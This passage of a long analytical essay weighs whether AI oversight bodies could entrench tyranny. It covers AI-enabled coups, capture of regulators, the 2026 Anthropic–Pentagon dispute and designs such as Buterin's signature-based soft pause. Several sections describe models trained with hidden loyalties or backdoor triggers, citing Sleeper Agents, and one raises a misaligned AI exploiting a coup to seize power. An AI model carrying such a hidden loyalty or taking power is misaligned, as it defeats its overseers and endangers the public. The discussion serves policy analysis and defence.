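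He doesn't think better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need for more surveillance. The threat to the regime came from skeptics inside the party who hid their doubts. This is a problem for decentralists who assume that monitoring leads directly to permanent rule.

Caplan may underrate another cause, which is that soldiers and officials sometimes stop obeying. A ruler needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and each of them can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had no intention of reforming. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

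### How AI could close these exits

The most important technologies Caplan worried about were brain scans that could reveal disloyal officials, drugs or genetic engineering that could make people docile, and medicine that could extend leaders' lives. He believes that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. AI could do several of these things without any advance in biology.

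AI could help a ruler find hidden doubters, because a model can read everything an official has written for twenty years and look for signs of doubt. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff for a population of some 16 million. Software could do much of that work with very few people, and it would have no doubts of its own unless someone had trained it badly. If AI could also fly the drones, run the ministries and do most of the work in the economy, soldiers could no longer bring down a government by changing sides, nor could workers by going on strike. Buterin described how past emperors were limited by their dependence on local agents, and this would remove that limit. A small group might also use the same machines to seize power.

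Succession is the hardest problem for a dictator to solve by ordinary means. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI with human-level abilities in every field could solve it. Institutions drift today because the people who run them die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Successors can't learn from a constitution what its founders would have thought about a case they never imagined. An AI that held the founders' values in detail could tell them, and it would not age. The same would be true of a working simulation of a founder's brain, if anyone learned to make one.

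The institution would also have to prevent these values from changing. It could store many copies of the AI in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that differed from the rest. If there were 101 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most of them would be corrupt at the same time would be less than one in 10<sup>70</sup>. In practice the copies would not be fully independent, and a flaw they all shared, or a hacker who reached them all, could defeat the scheme. An AI that learned from experience might still develop different values, so the institution could periodically restart it from the stored original and have other AIs check its decisions.

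Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an AI-run institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if it was strong enough to defend itself. It might be strong enough if, for instance, most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together. They claim only that this would be technically possible, not that it will happen. The institution could also preserve good values, such as those of a tolerant constitution, for as long as it could preserve a dictator's.

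The argument depends on the AI being faithful to whoever sets up the institution. If a dictator's AI is misaligned, it may preserve something the dictator never wanted, or get rid of him. So anyone who fears a permanent human tyranny of this kind has to expect that people will solve alignment, at least well enough for an AI to serve a ruler.

AI does less to protect a tyranny from richer rivals abroad than from the other things that could end it. AI could ease Caplan's dilemma for a dictator, because a closed country with millions of AI researchers might keep inventing things without foreign contact. But free countries would have AI researchers too, and could also borrow one another's ideas. A national tyranny would still risk falling behind unless it began with a large lead.

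Caplan's own numbers depend heavily on this point. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000 at 5%, which, as he said on Econlib (2008), is probably higher than most people think. His other estimates depend on conditions:

| If, over the next 1,000 years... | Chance of a lasting world tyranny |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
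| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| the same screening becomes cheap under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are guesses, as Caplan says, and he made them in 2008 with mostly other technologies in mind. Still, by his estimates, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under one world state as in a world with as many countries as now. His numbers also imply at most a 20% chance of a single world state, since he thought it would bring a 25% chance of lasting tyranny and put the overall chance at 5%.

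The two rows about genetic screening are closer to the decentralist argument about AI, since the technology is the same in both and the risk more than triples when the government controls how people use it. Caplan generally advised freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for governments. But his reason was that parents would want different things for their children, so their choices would keep people diverse, and that diversity doesn't help if one person's choice can kill millions.

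### What would a safety regime add?

A ruler could do most of this without a safety regime. Reading officials' messages, replacing soldiers with machines and storing a dictator's values require powerful AI and control of a state, and a government could have both without passing any law about AI safety. A licensing office might help by giving the ruler a list of everyone with powerful chips, but a tax office or customs service would also provide that list.

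A safety regime can help a tyranny last by removing its rivals. A single world project with a monopoly on AI would remove the last outside competitor and, by Caplan's reasoning, the last reliable way out of tyranny. A national licensing law would leave outside competitors in place, and Plan A would still leave two governments with strong reasons to distrust each other.

Caplan would probably reply that treaties expand in scope. The European Economic Community began with trade and became the European Union. He thought a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because the environment affects the whole economy. The same would surely be true of an AI agency. But the European example also suggests that the process is slow, and that countries can give up a good deal of sovereignty for decades without losing their freedom.

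Caplan worried most that exaggerated fears of catastrophe would be used to justify a world government, which would then decay into totalitarianism. He accepted that a small chance of this would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thought history showed that people usually underrate doing nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians could capture bodies set up to monitor dangerous technology. It argues that a permanent regime is not particularly likely, because it would have to solve serious technical problems and overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

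The same outcome could come about with no control at all, as Howard himself says. He expects companies with the full models to use them to build better ones, and companies with more users to collect more data, so that "the big companies get bigger" and others can't compete. He thinks licensing would make this worse but isn't the original cause. Computing power is already very unevenly spread. By Gomes's figures, the United States has about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%.

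In a 2006 paper, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggested that a country or bloc that made a breakthrough in something like AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world, without anyone agreeing to a world government. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could use the lead. His reply is reasonable if a breakthrough is a single invention that others can copy, but less convincing if, as Buterin fears, each advance in AI helps its owner make the next one sooner.

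Caplan thought that world government might emerge over centuries, but some people now expect it to take much less time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a chance of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, begins within ten years. Many of the means of making a regime last would then arrive in quick succession. Without a regulator, a few companies and two governments would enter those years far ahead of everyone else, so decentralists who believe the forecast can't assume that doing nothing is safe from tyranny. They have to show that power would spread faster than the leaders could use it.

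## Who could capture a central AI authority, and how?

Even if careful people set up an AI authority, others would eventually run it. Capture means an institution comes to serve its own insiders, a political faction, an industry or a foreign state instead of its stated purpose. How much the captor gains depends on what the authority holds. Someone who captures a licensing office can stop rivals from building AI, but still has to obtain strong AI elsewhere. If the authority is instead the only approved AI project, its captor gets the strongest AI in the world, and nobody outside has anything comparable.

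### Insiders

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

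*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, as Ceaușescu found. The same dependence makes coups difficult. Plotters rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army, so they have to convince other officers that the coup will succeed. Any of these officers can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, ran into this problem in December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of his generals later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers mostly held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement.

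Davidson and his co-authors describe three things that could make such an attempt succeed. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A government might replace soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping troops out of danger, but each replacement removes a person who could have refused an illegal order. If the AIs obey whoever is at the top, the president needs almost nobody's cooperation to carry out such an order.

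Someone could also capture a central AI by giving it a hidden loyalty. A person who controls a model's training could make it behave normally until it receives a signal, and then work for him. The army might test the model, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of drones. This is partly speculative, but researchers have built simple versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on if it helped to train its successor.

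The last is exclusive access. If a few people have AI far ahead of everyone else's, they can use thousands of copies to plan a coup and hack their opponents, who have no equally good AI to warn or defend them.

A single approved project would deliberately create exclusive access. It would also make a hidden loyalty in the model more useful to whoever planted it, because every ministry might use the same model and fewer outsiders would know enough to find the loyalty. A licensing office that never holds a model would add much less to this danger, though it could still help an insider at a licensed company by keeping out competitors.

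The Korean case is evidence that human refusal can stop a coup, but not that AI would remove this obstacle. An AI could refuse too, if its makers trained it to put the law above its commander. The plotters would also have to trust the AI. One reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power itself, because the plotter has to let the AI carry out the coup and cannot easily use other people to control it. If so, a captured project could produce the rogue AI that the authority was meant to prevent.

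### Industry

The standard account of how companies capture their regulators comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them. The state can forbid others to compete with a company, which the company cannot do itself.

Companies usually win these contests because each has much more at stake than any of its customers. Suppose a licensing rule raises the profits of four AI companies by $1 billion a year in total, at the expense of 300 million customers. Each company gains $250 million a year and will spend heavily to keep the rule, while each customer loses a little over $3 and will probably never hear of it. An AI regulator would also need experts, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to.

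One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. In the 33 years between its creation and his paper, the board had not let a single new major airline start up. An AI licensing office could also keep out new companies through steps that each look sensible. It might require tests that cost tens of millions of dollars, or insist that developers be able to withdraw a faulty model, which is impossible once they have published its weights. Such rules would give Andreessen's "bootleggers" their cartel even if every official sincerely cared about safety.

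But the harm to airline passengers was limited to high fares, and the arrangement ended. Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, over the objections of most big airlines, and abolished the board a few years later. A cartel of AI companies might be harder to break up, because its members could use their products to influence voters and officials much more effectively than an airline could. Still, the greater danger of industry capture is probably that it could lead to something worse. It keeps the number of leading developers small, which makes it easier for insiders to gain exclusive access and leaves a government fewer companies to bring under its control.

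### The American government and Anthropic

Stigler's theory doesn't fit the events of 2026 very well. The American government twice took drastic action against a leading AI company, using procurement and export laws rather than any AI licensing system.

The earlier dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts it. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted the company to allow all lawful uses. On February 24, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force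 it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The government's reasons were partly technical. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Claude was a black box and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according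 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon denied wanting the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth's larger complaint was that unelected executives were seeking a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a reasonable argument, and decentralists who distrust corporate power should take it seriously, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the army fights.

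But the government could have met that concern by buying from someone else. Judge Rita Lin wrote in her August 27 order that the Pentagon was free to do so, and that the wider measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. She found that Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down a model once the military had it running, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

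A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other law. It held, by two votes to one, that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot use old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

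This is fairly good evidence for the decentralists. A government tried to cripple a company that would not drop its ban on two uses that would be useful to a tyrant. Courts limited the damage, but nearly six months passed before Lin's ruling. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An official who controlled a license could have stopped Anthropic from selling to anyone.

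The dispute is awkward for decentralists in another way, because a company that refuses an order, like a soldier who refuses one, can stop the government only if nobody else will do the job. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Having more suppliers makes it more likely that one of them will agree, and a government with a good enough open-weight model doesn't have to ask any of them.

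The next confrontation, in June, was about who could use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The government cited national security but gave the company no specifics, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

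Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the episode began, following what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a Commerce Department review of the security concerns.

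The officials may well have been right to worry, since a model that is good at hacking could do a lot of harm without its safeguards. Anthropic said in a statement reported by LBC that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. But EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

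Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the June order public. Outsiders cannot tell a secret order issued honestly from one issued to help a friend or punish an enemy, so the public could not have known whether anyone had captured the process. Officials who decide which firms count as "trusted" also have a valuable favor to hand out.

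Officials would have a further conflict of interest if the state owned part of a company it regulated. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mention talk of the government taking shares in frontier AI companies. There is a precedent in the government's August 2025 agreement to take about a tenth of Intel, which it justified by arguing that taxpayers deserved a return on the company's subsidies. The same argument might apply to AI companies, and public ownership could spread the profits more widely. But the government would then lose money when its regulators held back the company's models, and would gain when they held back a rival's.

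### Foreign states

A foreign government that could break into the authority's computers might not need to influence anyone. The phone system provides two precedents, because phone companies have built in ways for the police to listen to calls.

The software that ran Vodafone's network in Greece included wiretapping functions. In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders secretly switched these on and copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to prepaid phones. Vodafone had not bought the part of the system for managing wiretaps, so its staff had no easy way to notice them. The tapping continued until March 2005, when engineers looking into undelivered text messages found the intruders' program. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence, but no court has settled who did it.

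The Salt Typhoon hackers, whom American officials link to the Chinese state, did something similar on a larger scale. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecom companies among their victims. The hackers took customers' call records and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. A list of wiretaps can show a foreign intelligence service which of its spies have been discovered. China denies involvement.

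An AI authority would hold records at least as useful. It might have a register of every large group of chips, logs of training runs, and test results describing the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models. If it could also switch chips off remotely, an intruder might be able to shut down a country's data centers in a crisis. If there were a single project, one organization would hold the strongest model's weights, and a spy who worked on training the model might plant a hidden loyalty in it.

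In an article on online age checks that Techdirt republished in August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that a body issuing everyone's proof of age is a single point of failure that attackers could target, and that a government could pressure it to cut off one person's internet access. A body that decided who could use AI would be open to the same pressure, from foreign governments as well as its own.

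The intruders in the phone cases listened to calls and stole records, though, which falls well short of capture. They did not gain control of the Greek government or the American phone network. If a foreign state stole the weights of a monopoly's best model, it would end the monopoly without gaining one itself. A foreign state is much more likely to spy on the authority or sabotage it than to run it secretly for years.

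Salt Typhoon is also weak evidence that decentralization would help. The hackers broke into nine separate companies, all of which had wiretap systems because federal law requires phone companies to have them. That legally required access made the companies useful targets. Requiring every data center to install a monitoring device could create the same weakness in all of them, even if hundreds of companies owned them.

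### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a small yearly chance of capture becomes a large chance overall if the authority lasts long enough. Suppose the chance that someone captures it in any given year is a constant h. The authority avoids capture for one year with probability 1 − h, and for T years with probability (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>, so the chance of capture at some point in those T years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>. At 1% a year, that is about 39% over 50 years.

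| Chance of capture per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

Nobody knows the right value of h, and it surely would not stay constant. It might be highest at the beginning, when the officials are inexperienced and AI is changing fast. If it were 5% a year for the first five years, a five-year pause would carry a 23% risk of capture, compared with 5% at a constant 1% a year. Or it might rise over time, because stronger AI makes the authority more worth capturing.

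Not knowing h also changes the estimated chance of capture. Suppose the authority is equally likely to be well designed, with a risk of 0.1% a year, or badly designed, with a risk of 1.9%. The average risk is still 1% a year, but the chance of capture over 50 years is about 33%, rather than the 39% that a known risk of 1% would give. An authority that has lasted 50 years without capture is more likely to be the well-designed kind, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more.

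The most important thing the formula leaves out is recovery. It counts only the first capture, but captures can be undone, as when Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. If an authority had a 1% chance each year of being captured, and the public had a 20% chance each year of taking it back once captured, it would be in the wrong hands only about 5% of the time in the long run. That would be bad but survivable. Whether anyone could take back an authority that held the strongest AI depends on whether AI closes off the ways in which past tyrannies ended.

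### How much does centralization add?

People can capture private companies and open markets too. The leader of a private AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, and a president could pressure several companies at once. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic and OpenAI are already concentrating power, and that Anthropic reduced the abilities of its most advanced model when customers used it to improve someone else's. This is an example of a private company deciding what everyone else can do with its best AI, though protecting a commercial lead is far less serious than a coup.

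Only part of the 39% risk comes from having an authority, because someone could gain the same sort of power without one, for example by taking over a leading company. If the chance of that were 0.6% a year, it would come to 26% over 50 years, so an authority that raised the yearly risk to 1% would add about 13 percentage points. If only one capture in ten became permanent and the rest were soon reversed, the authority would add about 2 points to the risk of a lasting tyranny. An authority that cut the risk of an equally bad AI catastrophe by 4 points would then be worth having, but it would not be if every capture were permanent, because it would add 13 points.

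Having many developers can make capture either more or less dangerous. Suppose five leading labs each have an independent 1% chance of capture in a given year. The chance that someone captures at least one of them is about 5%, compared with 1% for a single project with the same risk. But the chance that someone captures at least three is only about 1 in 100,000. Spreading AI across five labs therefore increases the danger if one captured lab is enough to take over a country, but greatly reduces it if the other labs could stop the captured one.

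However, the labs would not really be independent, because they hire from the same small group of experts, buy similar chips and answer to the same government. A president who wanted to control all five could threaten each of them with the same law. Competition among American companies is therefore much better protection against a company's scheming chief executive than against a scheming president. Protection against a president would have to come from courts and legislatures, or from developers in other countries.

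## Can AI oversight be designed so that no one can seize it?

People who want some oversight of AI can reply that an authority need not hold anything worth seizing. Its designers could give it one narrow power and divide that power among people with little reason to cooperate. The most detailed version from a decentralist comes from Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, his follow-up to *My techno-optimism*. Critics had told him that superintelligence might be only six years away, so somebody would have to slow down the dangerous work as well as speed up defenses.

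He first raises two problems with any such rule. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a very strong model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

### Liability

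His first choice is to let injured people sue. He considers four kinds of defendant:

- Users decide what the AI does. If they are liable, they will prefer tools that keep checking with a person to AIs that act alone. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, but the average customer has something to lose, so developers would want to sell products that keep customers out of court.
- Deployers, the companies that run a model as a service, usually have more money than users.
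- Developers who keep control of their models would have to use part of that control to prevent harm. Those who give control away would owe less.
- Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks on its way to a catastrophe could be liable too. That would give laboratories and data centers a strong reason to secure their computers.

Liability is very hard to capture. Under a liability system, nobody needs an official's permission to build AI, and a faction that wanted to control the outcomes would have to win over judges and juries in many places. But liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. Gomes adds that liability does little about misuse by people with no commercial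 motive, and Buterin concedes that it does not cover militaries.

### The soft pause

If liability is not enough, Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This "soft pause" would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a security chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware, the kind that fills data centers. They leave consumer devices alone.
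2. Every week, three major international bodies each sign a digital message. At least one of them has no military ties, but Buterin does not name any candidates. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.
3. The security chip looks for all three signatures. If one is missing, the hardware stops when the current week runs out.

The message does not name any device, so the signatures that keep one machine running will keep all of them running. A general who wanted an exemption for his own data center would need signatures that also kept his enemies' machines running. The signers might try to send them to him secretly, so the chip could also require proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. A law ordering data centers to shut down would make exemptions much easier to arrange, because the government could exempt its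 friends one at a time.

Buterin deliberately leaves the last 1–10% of compute running because he does not want kill switches in laptops or draconian measures against small countries. He also expects that the annoyance of going online every week for a signature would stop anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

The length of the delay would depend on how fast algorithms improve. At the slower rate Barnett cited, threefold a year, developers with a tenth of their old compute could train an equally good model after about two years, and those with a hundredth after about four. At the faster rate, sixtyfold a year, they would need only seven and thirteen months, respectively. Researchers also need compute to improve algorithms, so the real delay would probably be longer, and one to two years seems a reasonable guess.

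But hardware that companies bought before the rule would have no lock. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, the old machines' share of it would take more than three years to fall to a tenth, and more than six and a half to fall to a hundredth. Governments that waited until the danger was obvious would have to collect or alter the old machines, or accept a much smaller cut.

### Pressure on the signers

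The scheme's best feature is that signers can only let all the locked machines run or stop them all, so three corrupt signers could not give an ally better AI than everyone else's. They could still help an ally by stopping the machines, because a shutdown would hurt some countries more than others. A country with a secret stock of unlocked chips would gain a lot from one.

Coercion is more worrying. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, a government that controlled one signer could threaten to shut down most of the world's data centers. Requiring only two signatures would make this harder, but it would also make a necessary pause harder to start. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign. Suppose also that in a real emergency each has a 30% chance of signing when it should refuse, because of threats, bribes or doubt. If the signers act independently,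 the risks are:

| Signatures needed to keep running | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Failure to pause in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single body | 5% | 30% |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 22% |
| All three | 14% | 3% |

Buterin's rule seems right if a failed pause would be irreversible and a wrongful shutdown would last only days. But the 3% is surely too low, because the signers would not be independent. They would see the same ambiguous evidence and face the same angry governments. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan expects nearly everything important to run on AI eventually. Refusing to sign would then be like cutting off the electricity, and all three bodies might hesitate for the same good reasons.

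An attacker could also bypass the signers by stealing their keys or by making chips without locks. Buterin suggests random inspections to catch missing locks. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking that agreement could have secretly disabled its shutdown switches, and could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for other weaknesses. A delay of days could then be fatal, and weekly signatures allow a delay of up to seven days. Daily signatures would shorten the delay, but late signers and broken internet connections would cause more accidental shutdowns.

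### Divided keys in practice

Engineers have run something similar since 2010. The domain name system, the internet's address book, depends on a master key that helps computers confirm that an address is genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the key at two American sites. Each site has seven volunteers from various countries who hold credentials for the equipment, and nobody can use the key unless at least three of them take part. They meet a few times a year, follow a published script and broadcast the ceremony. Nobody is known to have misused the key. In 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days, but this did no harm because the volunteers produce signatures well before they are needed.

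The arrangement works because the task is routine, anyone can watch, and controlling the key would not help anyone run a country. AI signers could work just as openly, but they would have to make hard decisions quickly under pressure from governments with much at stake.

Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game, also divided control, but the safeguard failed. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers, and one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In November 2021 the organization behind a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 hackers got into Sky Mavis, obtained all five signatures and stole about $600 million. The theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, went unnoticed for six days.

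Ronin's designers required multiple signatures but didn't make sure the signers were independent. Three international bodies would have the same weakness if they relied on the same government for money or the same company for security. An expiry date on the temporary permission would probably have prevented the Ronin theft.

### Courts, whistleblowers and expiry dates

No signature scheme can show whether a model is dangerous, so most oversight depends on people's judgment. In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend dividing power so that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend that armed forces buy military AI from several suppliers, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, that several independent groups have access to the strongest AI, and that legislatures have their own technical experts. They advise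 against a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among the public, the state, businesses and AI systems, with AI systems treated as a fourth actor in society. It would also divide authority between levels of government, as a federal constitution does. The proposal accounts for AI's growing power, but an AI that was secretly loyal to someone would not check that person's power. The design also assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little guidance on China.

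American surveillance law shows that such checks can work together, but slowly. From 2006, a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of the law. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. In May 2015, an appeals court ruled the program illegal. The law behind it expired a few weeks later, which forced Congress to act, and it ended the bulk collection. A court and Congress had overseen the agency throughout, but they did little to stop the program until the public learned of it through the leak.

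Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution, so potential whistleblowers have good reason to want better protection. A 2025 California law forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks. A national AI authority would need protections that also covered classified work, where whistleblowers are least protected.

Courts could also limit how an AI authority uses licenses. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, suggests what these protections might look like. A censor had to decide quickly, and could keep a film off the screen only by going to court and proving the case. Under a similar rule,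 the American government would have had to defend its June 2026 order against Anthropic before a judge.

A judge cannot evaluate a dangerous model in an afternoon, so an authority might need the power to block one immediately. The block could end automatically after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. The authority itself could also expire on a set date, which would give a small yearly risk of capture less time to accumulate. But Congress renewed the surveillance law several times before 2015, and a faction that controlled the legislature could renew an AI law just as easily.

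### Sharing control among countries

Other governments can check a president who controls his own courts and legislature. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each shut down the other's AI chips, but would lose their own by doing so. The critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan includes no procedure for deciding what to forbid, so the two presidents would have to bargain and threaten each other. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether an AI is dangerous, and either government might shut down the other's chips for an unrelated reason. The critic prefers something like the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, but that can also break down. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

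One of Plan A's designers replied that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the current situation, and invited better ideas. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks bargaining is the main obstacle, because a shared danger does not settle who sets the limits, who inspects sites with military links, or who keeps the technological lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges that tracking chips would be technically enough to enforce limits on training today, but accepts that the political will does not exist.

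Governments could still prepare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that governments build the capability for a coordinated halt before deciding whether to use it, which is close to Buterin's idea. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants American and Chinese officials to start preparing verification measures in their existing talks.

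Buterin has also suggested splitting a model's weights physically among several countries, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If three countries each held a third of a model, a spy or corrupt official in one of them could not copy all of it, and any of the three countries could stop the model from running. The model would run more slowly because data would have to cross borders at every step.

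None of these designs works equally well against every captor:

| Design | Insiders | A faction in government | A foreign state | Speed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Fairly good | Good | Poor | Acts mostly after the harm |
| Soft pause | Good | Good if the signers are abroad | Moderate | Up to a week, once a signer refuses |
| Courts and published rules | Good | Good while courts are independent | Poor | Weeks or months |
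| Whistleblower protection | Good | Moderate | Poor | Unpredictable |
| Expiry dates | Moderate | Moderate | Poor | No delay until renewal |
| Control shared among countries | Good | Good | Good against one state acting alone | Days to years |

An authority could avoid much of the delay by letting one official order a short halt and requiring several independent approvals for anything more, such as a longer halt, an exemption or access to a model's weights. A corrupt official could still do real damage with a short halt, but could not easily use it to rule a country.

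### Why decentralists disagree about these designs

Buterin accepts the soft pause because it restricts everyone equally and does little harm until someone uses it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) rejects "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves and release an aligned AI just before their rivals catch up. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race, since both depend on the leaders being the good guys. Alexander defends Plan C, but he and Buterin disagree less than that suggests. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments.

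Other decentralists doubt that a careful design would survive politics. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a compromise between accelerationists and safety advocates makes sense as an ideal but not in legislative politics. Alexander partly agrees. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares Plan A's chip rules to America's inspection and registration requirements for drugs like Xanax, which have not produced a police state. But he admits that a government could pass the plan's ban on new open-weight models and drop the requirement to publish algorithms. Legislators could similarly keep Buterin's kill switch and drop the foreign signers.

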